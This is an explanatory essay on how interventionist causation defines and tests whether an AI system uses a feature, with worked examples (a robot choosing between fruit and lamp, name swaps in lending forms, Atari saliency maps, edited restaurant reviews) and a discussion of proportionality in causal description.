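# Which features does an AI system use in its decisions? Definitions and tests from interventionist causation

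## What does it mean to say that a system uses a feature?

An AI system uses a feature of its situation if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change what the system does. This definition comes from the interventionist theory of causation, in which a cause is something one could change in order to change its effect. The philosopher James Woodward gave the theory its best-known philosophical form in 2003, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out much of the mathematics. People who study neural networks later borrowed the idea because finding information inside a network does not show that the output depends on it.

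Suppose an engineer can recover each job applicant's gender from the numbers inside a model that ranks them. The ranking may depend on gender, or it may be exactly what it would be if the applicants' genders were different. An employer would want to know which, and recovering gender more accurately would not answer that.

### Policies, features and internal states

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The rule is now usually a neural network, a series of simple arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs score well. The network computes many intermediate numbers, which make up its internal state. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the network at a chosen point into an upstream part, which turns the input into an internal state, and a downstream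 part, which turns that state into the output.

A feature is a property of the situation that can take different values, such as the side on which a piece of fruit lies or the gender of an applicant. Engineers also use the word for something inside the network. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, finds both senses in a 2020 paper on image models by Olah and colleagues, where features are sometimes parts of the network connected by weights and sometimes things like a dog's head. Philosophers call the dog's head the content and the part of the network that stands for it the vehicle. From here on, "feature" means the content.

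Harding argues that we need a theory of feature use even though anyone who has the weights can calculate everything the network will do, because this complete low-level description reveals very little about how the network handles higher-level properties. The weights are a list of numbers, and none of them is labelled "gender".

### Correlated, encoded, used

People often slide between three claims about a feature and a decision.

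The weakest claim about a feature and a decision is that they are correlated, so that knowing the feature helps to predict the decision. Correlation describes the cases someone happens to have observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* works through the standard cautionary example of a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the reading predicts the weather, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading)) equals P(storm). The "do" means that someone set the reading rather than observed it.

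A feature is encoded if its value can be read off the network's internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to guess the feature from the internal state alone. Information theory gives the claim an exact form. The information that an internal state h carries about a feature Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z at the start and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. For a feature with two equally likely values, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe that never errs shows that h carries the whole bit. A probe that errs sometimes still puts a floor under the quantity, which is why Harding accepts a successful probe as proof that the information is there.

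Decoding a feature from a system's internal states shows only that the states encode it, not that the system uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond understood it. Internal states preserve most of what was in the input, as Harding points out, so a sufficiently powerful probe can recover a great deal from them. The probe may also learn to compute the feature itself.

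To say that a system uses a feature is to say that some intervention on the feature would change the system's decision. Correlation and decoding accuracy, however high, do not establish this. A system can also use a feature that has no correlation with its output, and explaining how requires a causal model.

### Woodward's definition

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from those of its parents. Variables without parents are given a value directly, and running the model means computing the others from them in order. Neural networks fit this definition without modification.

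Their own small example is a circuit with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. A gate B1 outputs 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and the output C does the same for B1 and B2. An intervention on B2 overrides its gate and holds B2 at some chosen value, whatever A3 and A4 may be. Everything else in the circuit keeps working as before, which is what makes it possible to credit any change in C to B2. (An intervention has to meet several further conditions, all meant to ensure that it reaches the effect only through the variable it targets.)

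Flipping A1 flips B1, and therefore C, whatever the other inputs are. But if the four inputs are independent coin tosses, C is 1 half the time whether A1 is 1 or 0. Someone who only recorded A1 and C would find no correlation between them, even though C depends on A1 in every case.

Under Woodward's basic definition, X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, some intervention on X would change Y. For a policy, X is a feature of the situation and Y is an effect variable, the outcome whose change we choose to measure. The policy uses the feature, with respect to that effect variable, if some intervention on the feature would change the variable.

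The word "some" makes this a weak requirement. A feature counts as used even if it changes only one decision in a million or matters only in unusual circumstances. The definition doesn't measure how often a feature matters or how much.

The definition also concerns total effects. Suppose X raises Y by 6 directly, but also raises Z by 2, and each unit of Z lowers Y by 3. The two effects cancel, so intervening on X alone does not change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such an X as a direct but not a total cause of Y, because intervening on X changes Y when a separate intervention holds Z fixed. A policy with this structure does not use X in the sense defined here, even though parts of the network always respond to X.

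Critics have long called theories of this kind circular, because to intervene on something is already to cause it to change. Defenders concede that the theory cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal. They reply that checking whether an intervention on X was clean requires knowledge of other causal relations, but not of the relation between X and Y, so an experiment can still teach the experimenter something new. The objection is even weaker for networks. Nobody doubts that a network's arithmetic is causal in the relevant sense, and people want to know which features of the world affect the network's output through it.

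### A robot, a fruit and a lamp

A robot at a junction turns left (−1) or right (+1). F is the side with a piece of fruit and L is the side with a lamp, both coded the same way. The robot's network has two hidden units, h1 = F and h2 = L, and computes the score 2·h1 + h2. The robot turns right if the score is positive and left otherwise. The fruit and the lamp can each be on either side, so there are four possible situations.

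| Fruit F | Lamp L | h1 | h2 | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | left |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | left |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | right |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | right |

Moving the fruit from left to right without moving the lamp raises the score by 4 and reverses the turn in every case, so the robot uses the fruit's position.

The lamp is harder to classify. The network encodes it perfectly, since h2 is the lamp's position and a probe on that unit would never make a mistake. Moving the lamp from left to right raises the score by 2, from −3 to −1 or from +1 to +3, but never changes the turn. So the robot uses the lamp if the effect variable is the score, but not if it is the turn. The claim that the robot "uses the lamp" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the effect variable.

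Suppose the robot turned right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the usual logistic function. Moving the lamp to the right would then raise the chance of a right turn from about 5% to 27% when the fruit is on the left, and from 73% to 95% when it is on the right. Language models also assign a probability to each possible next word, so anyone who studies one has to choose whether to treat the probabilities or the chosen word as the output.

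Whether a system uses a feature also depends on the background circumstances. At a junction with no fruit (F = 0), the score is just L, and the robot turns towards the lamp every time. If we include such junctions among the circumstances we consider, the robot does use the lamp for its turns. The lamp's effect on the score was a sign of this, which is a reason to look at scores even when one only cares about actions.

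### Use as a part of representation

Philosophers of cognitive science drew a similar distinction while asking what makes an internal state represent something. Most of them thought that carrying information was not enough. Harding collects their conditions into three criteria for saying that a pattern of internal states represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property (Information). The system must use that information to perform its task (Use). And it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to represent the property incorrectly on some input (Misrepresentation).

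The last of these matters because people often want to explain errors. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a state inside the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

Harding then turns Use and Misrepresentation into experiments on the internal state. To test Use, an experimenter edits the state so that plausible probes predict the property with less confidence, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the output gets worse by the standard of the task, the system was using the information. To test Misrepresentation, the experimenter edits the state towards the true value and checks whether the output improves. In the waltzes example, the experimenter shifts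 the state towards "noun" and checks whether BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

Harding's Use is close to Woodward's notion of a cause, but the two can disagree because Harding's test erases a feature, while Woodward's changes it to another value. Suppose the robot's task is to turn towards the fruit. Setting h2 to 0 erases the information about the lamp and makes the score ±2. Every turn stays correct, so on Harding's test the robot does not use the lamp. Setting h1 to 0 erases the information about the fruit and leaves a score equal to L, so the robot turns towards the lamp. That is wrong in the two situations where fruit and lamp are on opposite sides, but correct in the two where they are on the same side. If success is judged by the turn alone, Harding's test therefore detects no use of the fruit in the two same-side situations, although moving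 the fruit would have reversed the turn in all four. A graded measure of success would close this gap, because the score falls from 3 to 1 in size even where the turn stays correct.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers a rival list of four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman says that much of this overlaps with Harding, but the list differs in three ways. Yetman's "features" include objects, concepts and propositions as well as properties, the conditions do not mention a particular task, and there is no misrepresentation criterion.

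Yetman argues that tying representation to a task makes the explanation too narrow. Someone who has a map of Toronto can get from any point in the city to any other, and the map should help to explain all of those trips, not only the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. That seems right about maps, but it is less clear that the argument helps with defining use. The robot's lamp makes a difference to one effect variable and none to another, so we have to say which one we mean by "behaviour related to the lamp" before we can answer the question about use. Yetman's broad class of behaviour is still a choice of effect variable, though one that covers more behaviour.

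Yetman's argument about misrepresentation is stronger. A driver who holds a good map upside down will reliably get lost, and one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that has only the highways right. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure, which also depend on what the system does with the state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for attributing beliefs to language models, likewise treats Harding's third criterion as redundant for its purposes. The criterion is also unnecessary for deciding whether a system uses a feature, because an intervention can change the decision even if the internal state isn't capable of error.

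### Useful, usable and used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates use from three properties that are easy to confuse with it. An internal state may carry information. That information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, meaning one that later stages of processing could read. And the system may actually use it, meaning that the state has a causal effect on later stages.

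Their examples show the difference between useful information and a usable format. A rat looking for food in a maze gains nothing from knowing the texture of the walls until it starts to look for a place to climb out. Information about texture can thus become useful with no change in the state that carries it. The retina's output contains the useful information needed to identify an object, but in a form so tangled that the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which can be read only with the key. A common test of usable format is whether a linear probe, the simplest kind, can read the feature, but this test relies on a guess about what the rest of the system can read.

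Evidence that a system uses a feature must go beyond evidence that it carries information about that feature. When a person watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they are drifting overall, many neurons carry relevant information about direction, much of it easy to read, but possibly only some of these neurons affect the judgement. Researchers made the case for one brain area, MT, by showing that stimulating it in monkeys changed their decisions. Experiments that change the stimulus instead of the brain can sometimes provide such evidence too. If a frog strikes at a cardboard cutout that shares only a worm's general shape and movement, it is natural to infer that the frog relies only on those features of worms, provided that the odd stimulus has not triggered a different mechanism.

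Baker and colleagues use these properties to define three levels at which researchers talk about representation: as information, as usable information, and as information in use. They insist that the levels are not a ranking. The third level, for instance, leaves out states that have no effect yet. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone cannot act on its meaning, but the stored phrase may matter a good deal once they begin to learn the language. Similarly, the robot's lamp unit has no effect on the turn now, but a modest change in two weights would make the unit control it.

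Still, a claim at one level needs evidence from that level, and researchers seem to find this hard. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some said they thought at the level of use but published at the level of usability. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one they thought at. The poll was informal, but its results are consistent with decoding being easy and causal tests being laborious, at least in brains.

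### When the fruit and the lamp always agree

Suppose the lamp hung directly above the fruit throughout the robot's training, so that F = L in every trial. Then only the first and last rows of the table occurred, and the robot turned towards both the fruit and the lamp every time.

A different network, with the score F + 2L, would have produced the same turns, scores and rewards. So would any network with the score aF + bL where a + b = 3, because the score is always 3F when F and L are equal. But when the fruit and the lamp separate, the robot follows the fruit if a is larger than b and the lamp if b is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two systems of equations. Both imply the same correlations among three variables, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but they imply different results for an intervention on one of the variables.

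Probing does no better here, because a probe trained on these trials could predict the fruit's position perfectly from h1 and equally well from h2, which responds only to the lamp. The engineer could report that both units encode the fruit's position, and the report would be consistent with all the training data.

The candidates give different results on a trial that training never included. When the fruit is on the left and the lamp is on the right, the score 2F + L is −1 and the robot turns left, while the score F + 2L is +1 and the robot turns right.

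## How can a feature be changed from outside to see whether the decision follows?

The robot's training left open whether it follows the fruit or the lamp, and one trial with the two on opposite sides would settle it. To run that trial, someone has to move the lamp without changing anything else that affects the robot's turn, and avoiding those other changes is the hard part. In a behavioural intervention like this one, the experimenter changes a feature of the environment or the input and observes the decision. This requires no access to the network's internal state, so outsiders can try it on a commercial system.

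### Woodward's conditions

Woodward defines an intervention relative to two variables, a supposed cause X and an effect Y. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an action I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so whatever used to determine X no longer does.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
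3. I is not itself the effect of something that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Let X be the lamp's position and Y the robot's turn. If a bracket held the lamp above the fruit during training, the first condition requires the engineer to unscrew the bracket. An engineer who stands in front of the camera while moving the lamp violates the second condition, because the robot may be turning away from the engineer. The encyclopedia's example of this violation is a drug trial in which taking a pill makes patients feel better although the drug does nothing.

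The third condition fails if the engineer looks at the fruit before deciding where to put the lamp. The lamp's position would then predict the turn even if the robot ignored the lamp. The fourth condition fails if a colleague happens to move the fruit just as the engineer moves the lamp.

The exception in the fourth condition matters if the lamp lights the fruit. Moving the lamp then leaves the fruit in the dark, and the robot may fail to find the fruit. The conditions allow this, because the darkness results from moving the lamp and so is part of the lamp's total effect. To find out whether the robot responds to the lamp itself, the engineer also has to keep the fruit equally bright, perhaps with a second light.

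The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* reports the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger's argument that a theory of causation can do without these conditions. He thinks it is enough to imagine X set to a new value, by a small miracle if necessary. He may be right about the definition, but experimenters have to actually change X, and they can use the conditions to decide what to check.

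### Editing a game, a sentence and a form

Games are the easiest case, because the software stores the position of every object as a number. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish changing this stored state from changing the pixels. If the experimenter changes an enemy's stored position, the game draws the new picture itself. Painting over the pixels, which Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, leaves the enemy where it was and can produce a picture that the game would never draw. They also use the term "fat-hand", from causal modelling, for an edit that changes something relevant that the experimenter meant to leave alone. For instance, teleporting the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

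A sentence has no stored state to edit, so an experimenter has to change a feature by changing words. Suppose a program predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and an experimenter wants to know whether it uses the quality of the food. One review reads "The food was cold, so we sent it back." Replacing "cold" with "delicious" changes the quality of the food but leaves a sentence that makes little sense. If the predicted rating changes, the program may be responding to the food or to the oddness. The edit violates Woodward's second condition because it can affect the output through the oddness, even though his conditions do not mention natural-looking inputs. "The food was delicious, so we ordered more" reads better, but it changes more words, and any of them might introduce a second feature.

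Researchers often test language models' hiring decisions by swapping names, but a new name can change more than the feature being tested. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its lending model uses gender, so it changes "Gerald" to "Chloe" on a form. The new name suggests a woman, but also someone several decades younger. If the form lists a job that began in 1985, the applicant now looks unusual too. "Geraldine" would be a better choice, although the form would still contradict itself if it mentioned "his wife" further down.

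An edit with a side effect can still be informative if the experimenter can measure the side effect separately and subtract it, as Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Suppose changing "Gerald" to "Chloe" raises the model's score by 5 points, while changing it to "Tyler", a young man's name, raises it by 3. Gender then accounts for 2 points, provided that "Chloe" and "Tyler" suggest the same age and that the effects of age and gender are additive.

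Dong uses obesity as an example. Diet and exercise both reduce it, but exercise also improves health in other ways, so a trial that reduces obesity through diet and one that reduces it through exercise may find different effects on mortality. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman took such disagreements as a reason to study diet and exercise instead of obesity. Dong replies that the disagreement may come entirely from the treatments' side effects, in which case obesity itself could still have a definite effect.

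### When a feature can change in more than one way

Sometimes the problem is the feature itself, and a more careful edit won't fix it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In their simplified, hypothetical model, LDL tends to cause heart disease and HDL tends to prevent it. Each can be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high.

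| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium can prevent heart disease or promote it. The probability of the disease becomes 0.1 if the doctor does so with high HDL and 0.8 if the doctor does so with high LDL, compared with about 0.48 in the whole population. Observing people whose total cholesterol is already medium does not reveal the effect of either intervention, because their rate of heart disease is about 0.61, given the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume.

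A randomised trial would give a precise answer, but the answer would depend on which drug the researchers happened to use, and they could not tell this from the trial. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They contrast it with a case in which both ways of reaching the medium level give a probability of 0.3, so the effect on this disease is determinate whichever drug is used.

The robot's situation has ambiguous features too. Let N be the number of objects on the right, counting the fruit and the lamp. If we set N to 1 by putting the fruit on the right, the score is +1 and the robot turns right. If we use the lamp instead, the score is −1 and it turns left. So we can't say what the robot does when there is one object on the right without specifying which object it is.

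In such cases, Dong advises replacing the ambiguous variable with its components. Holding one component fixed while changing the total would be equivalent, since that changes only the other component. But Dong does not recommend always using the finest description available, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases, which may justify a little ambiguity.

People may also disagree about what a feature consists of. Dong argues that this is true of race. On some views, changing a person's race would mean changing only some biological traits, while on others it would also mean changing their upbringing or ancestry. Dong concludes that researchers should by default avoid treating race as a cause. Swapping the name on a form avoids part of this dispute because it measures the effect of the name and whatever the model associates with it, so the bank should report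 the result as an effect of the name.

### Which actions count as interventions?

So far we have assumed that people can agree on whether an action was an intervention on a given variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses an imagined conversation to show how this assumption can fail. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. Eventually he finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, and Sofia declares that her prediction was right.

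Her prediction could not have failed, because she accepted an action as "setting B" only if A stayed the same. If B caused A, a proper intervention on B would have changed A, and she would have rejected that intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if an action counts as an intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention, then every causal model that fits the passive observations will pass every test.

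They go on to list four requirements for deciding which actions count, all of which look reasonable:

- An action whose results match the model's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates a dependence between variables that the model's causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

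Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying all four is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change anything. A test that a model can fail must therefore violate at least one of the four.

One of their alternatives is to count only the simplest action that gives the variable its new value. This needs a measure of simplicity, and the result can depend on which one is used. In their example, a person stands at one of six positions, three on the left with rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and three on the right with −1, +1 and −1. When the person picks positions at random, going left earns +1 two thirds of the time. The same is true when someone makes the person go left, if the simplest way of going left is to pick any left-hand position at random. But if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the person always goes to the middle left-hand position, which is nearest, and always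 gets −1.

It is easier to decide which actions count without presupposing the causal model for AI policies than for Omar's two quantities, because we already know that the input affects the output and not the other way round. But a milder form of Sofia's mistake is still possible. Someone who is sure that the bank's model uses gender can dismiss every negative result by saying that the edit also changed age, and someone who is sure that it doesn't can dismiss every positive result in the same way. Testers can avoid this by deciding which edits count before they see the decisions, and on grounds that don't refer to those decisions.

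Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, suggests taking the complete physical state of the world at a moment, changing only the part where the event happens, and letting the laws of physics run forward. In a game, this means overwriting an enemy's stored position, leaving every other number alone and running the program, which can be done without assuming which features the agent uses. Hall accepts that many local changes would fit a description such as "Suzy did not throw the rock", and proposes using a default, such as Suzy standing idle. The name on a form has no obvious default, since a blank name field is itself unusual.

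### An average effect of zero

Suppose the bank's model handles 100 applications, 50 for car loans and 50 for business loans. It approves men for car loans and women for business loans, and refuses everyone else. The bank submits each form twice, first with a man's name and then with a woman's, using names that differ in no other relevant way.

| Loan | Forms | Approved as a man | Approved as a woman | Changed to yes | Changed to no |
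|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Business | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Changing the name reversed all 100 decisions, 50 from no to yes and 50 from yes to no. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the average effect of the change is (50 × 1 + 50 × (−1)) / 100 = 0, and the approval rate is 50% both before and after.

The model uses gender by Woodward's definition, which requires only that some intervention on gender change the decision in some circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly defines the effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as the value of Y under do(x) minus its value under do(x′). Here the effect is +1 for business loans and −1 for car loans. Dong discusses the same kind of cancellation and notes that a causal diagram with no arrow from X to Y would mislead, but that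 adding the arrow would probably mislead as much because it would not show that the effect changes direction.

If changing a feature switches a share p of decisions to yes and a share q to no, the average effect is p − q, and the share of decisions that change is p + q. In an ordinary drug trial, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so researchers can estimate p − q but usually cannot observe p + q. A bank can submit the same form twice, changing only the feature, and count the changed decisions directly, and it should report both numbers.

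Random variation in a model's answers can look like an effect of the name. A language model that approved every form with probability 0.5, whatever the name, would still give different answers to the two versions about half the time. The experimenter should therefore compare the probability of approval for each version, or check how often the answer changes when the model gets the same form twice.

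Even if p + q is zero, the result applies only to the forms in the test. The robot ignored the lamp in all four situations with fruit but followed it at a junction without fruit. A single clean edit that changes a decision proves that the system uses the feature. To prove that the system doesn't use it, the test must cover every circumstance of interest and find no changed decisions.

### Saliency maps in Atari games

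A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that matter most to a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch at a time and measures how much the output changes. This method intervenes on pixels, but people often treat the maps as evidence about features. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on game-playing agents and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims that relied on saliency maps. Only 3 of those claims came with further or more direct experimental evidence.

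They then tested three such claims. They trained agents on the Atari games Breakout and Amidar, using a version of the games that let them edit the stored state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel appears bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright region with it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, and in a further test moved the ball and paddle too. The bright region did not reliably follow the tunnel, and the tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its position on the screen.

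Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so Atrey and colleagues changed it in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. All four changes altered the reward that the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly reduced it.

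So the agent apparently used the displayed score, which a human player could ignore. Atrey and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised which move went with which score, since Amidar plays out the same way every time. The edited displays were unlike anything in training, which may have caused some of the damage. But unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain why the resets and random numbers did more harm than the score that counted down from 3,000, which was also unfamiliar. The saliency maps reflected almost none of this, as the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from only 0.04 to 0.27.

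The last claim was that the agent attends to nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues tested it by moving enemies nearer and farther away. For the five enemies, correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The Breakout and enemy tests used saliency as the effect variable, not the agent's moves. They show that saliency maps are a poor guide to what an agent uses, but not that the agents ignored tunnels or enemies. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test those hypotheses.

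### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Atari's Pong, a simple program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is almost always close to the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions pass through a readable list of objects and their relations, and noticed that these agents relied on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent from ordinary deep-learning agents, those agents played much worse, although the ball was still fully visible.

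A screen with only one paddle is unlike anything the agents had met, so their failure might have been a reaction to the strange picture. A later test by Delfosse and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), goes some way towards answering this. They kept the opponent on the screen but made it stop moving after it returned the ball. This makes the game easier, if anything, and yet the agents' performance again fell sharply. The same paper reports large drops on simplified versions of many other Atari games. (CoinRun, a game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level during training, raises a similar question about an agent's goals.)

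### Edited restaurant reviews

Changing one feature of a text requires human editors, or something that can replace them. In *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues (2022) asked people to rewrite about 2,300 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance). The edits brought the collection to about 15,000 texts. Other people then rated each aspect of each text, which gives a direct check on whether changing the opinion of the food also changed the apparent quality of the service.

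The measured effect for each pair of reviews is the difference between a model's outputs for the original and the edited version. Abraham and colleagues used these differences to grade methods for estimating a concept's effect without access to the edited review. A crude baseline, which looked up another review with the desired combination of opinions, was competitive with several purpose-built methods. Because the effect is measured separately for each review, opposite effects cannot cancel out as they did in the bank's average.

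Human editing is slow and expensive. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat et al., 2023) instead used a language model, prompting it to change one concept and keep the others fixed. The model's edits gave good estimates of the effects measured with human edits. This makes large tests affordable, but the experimenter has to check that the model changed only the intended concept.

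## How finely should the feature be described?

An experimenter who changes a feature cleanly and sees the decision change still has to decide how to describe that feature. Replacing "Gerald" with "Geraldine" on the bank's form changes both the applicant's apparent gender and whether the applicant is called Geraldine. If the decision changes, both features count as used under Woodward's definition. But someone who reads that the model uses gender will expect a similar effect from replacing "Robert" with "Roberta", while someone who reads that it uses the name "Geraldine" will not.

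Philosophers call a cause proportional to its effect if the cause is described in neither too much nor too little detail. Much of the debate about this idea centers on an example involving a pigeon.

### Red or scarlet?

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was red, or because it was scarlet?

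Yablo's answer uses a relation called screening off. A possible cause x screens off another possible cause y if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the debate, gives his definition as follows:

- x is enough for the effect if x screens off every more specific version of itself.
- x is required for the effect if no more general version of x screens it off.
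- x is proportional to the effect if it is both enough and required.

The target's being scarlet is enough to make Sophie peck, but it isn't required. She would still have pecked if the target had been another shade of red, such as crimson, so red screens off scarlet. Being coloured is not enough, because a target that was coloured but not red might have been green, and Sophie would have ignored it. Red is both enough and required, because she would have pecked at any shade of red, and no more general property would have produced the peck without red.

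These tests compare a cause only with more specific and more general versions of itself, and that restriction matters for neural networks. In the robot, the hidden unit h1 screens off the fruit, because the robot would have turned the same way if h1 had kept its value while the fruit moved. If this disqualified the fruit, nothing outside a network could cause its decisions. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo rejects as absurdly strong the demand that a cause pass such tests against every other candidate. He calculates that if any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, two candidates have a 56% chance of both failing, and five have a 98% chance of all failing.

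### Woodward's two versions

Woodward applied the idea to variables, so one must also state the alternatives to red or scarlet. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall 2014) criticises his 2010 version, in which a proportional variable gives accurate information about when each value of the effect occurs, and no other information. Every change in the cause should go with a change in the effect. The variable red/non-red is proportional, but scarlet/non-scarlet is not, because it wrongly implies that Sophie would ignore crimson. A variable that lists every shade separately is accurate but not proportional, because changing scarlet to crimson does not change the effect.

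The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to such requirements with a numerical example. Suppose Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. X = 3 was not necessary for Y = 6, but that would be a strange reason to deny that X = 3 caused it.

Woodward agrees with them about the example. He reformulated proportionality in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) and again in a later book, and he summarises the later version in a blog post, *Proportionality*. He says a causal claim should avoid falsity, which is asserting a dependence that doesn't exist, and minimise omission, which is leaving out dependences that do. "Sophie pecked because the target was some colour or other" falsely implies that she would peck at a green target. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" omits that she would also peck at a crimson one. Omission is a matter of degree, so one claim can be more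 proportional than another without the other being false.

This later version no longer penalises unnecessary detail. The philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo illustrate this with a light bulb in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. A two-position switch controls the bulb perfectly, and so would a ten-position dial that turned it on in five of its positions. The switch and the dial now both count as fully proportional, although much of the dial's detail is redundant. The survey's companion, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, points out that with this change Woodward gave up trying to show that coarse descriptions are better than fine ones, and claims only that they are sometimes good enough.

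### Is the scarlet claim false, or just unhelpful?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with saying that scarlet caused the peck. Some hold that the statement is false, because causes have to be proportional. Others, including Woodward, hold that it is true but explains less than it could. A third group thinks it is misleading in conversation. We normally expect people to say no more than they need to, so anyone who mentions scarlet suggests that the exact shade mattered.

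In 1992 Yablo wrote that proportionality normally favours one candidate cause over another but is not a strict requirement. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, however, he states it as a condition that every cause must meet.

*Part I* attributes an objection to the conversational view to Cei Maslen. The view assumes that "scarlet caused the peck" gives more information than necessary, but in one respect it gives less than "red caused the peck", which conveys that any shade of red would have worked.

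The scarlet claim is true under a definition of use that requires only that some intervention on the feature change the decision. Changing the target from scarlet to green is such an intervention, and it stops the pecking. We therefore cannot use proportionality to determine whether a system uses a feature, but it can help us choose among true reports. The choice matters in practice, because a bank that learns only that its model uses the name "Geraldine" might delete that name from its forms and believe it has solved the problem.

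### Scarlet or cyan?

Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's 2010 condition does not even favour red over scarlet. She considers a variable with two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and changing it back restarts it, so every change in the cause goes with a change in the effect. Scarlet/cyan therefore meets the condition as well as red/non-red does.

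The trick works for almost any event. Suppose a car took a bend at 50 mph and crashed, but would not have crashed at 30 mph or less. The variable "50 mph or 20 mph" matches the outcome as well as "over 30 mph or not" does. We can always construct such a variable by taking the exact circumstances that led to an event as one value and equally exact circumstances that would have prevented it as the other.

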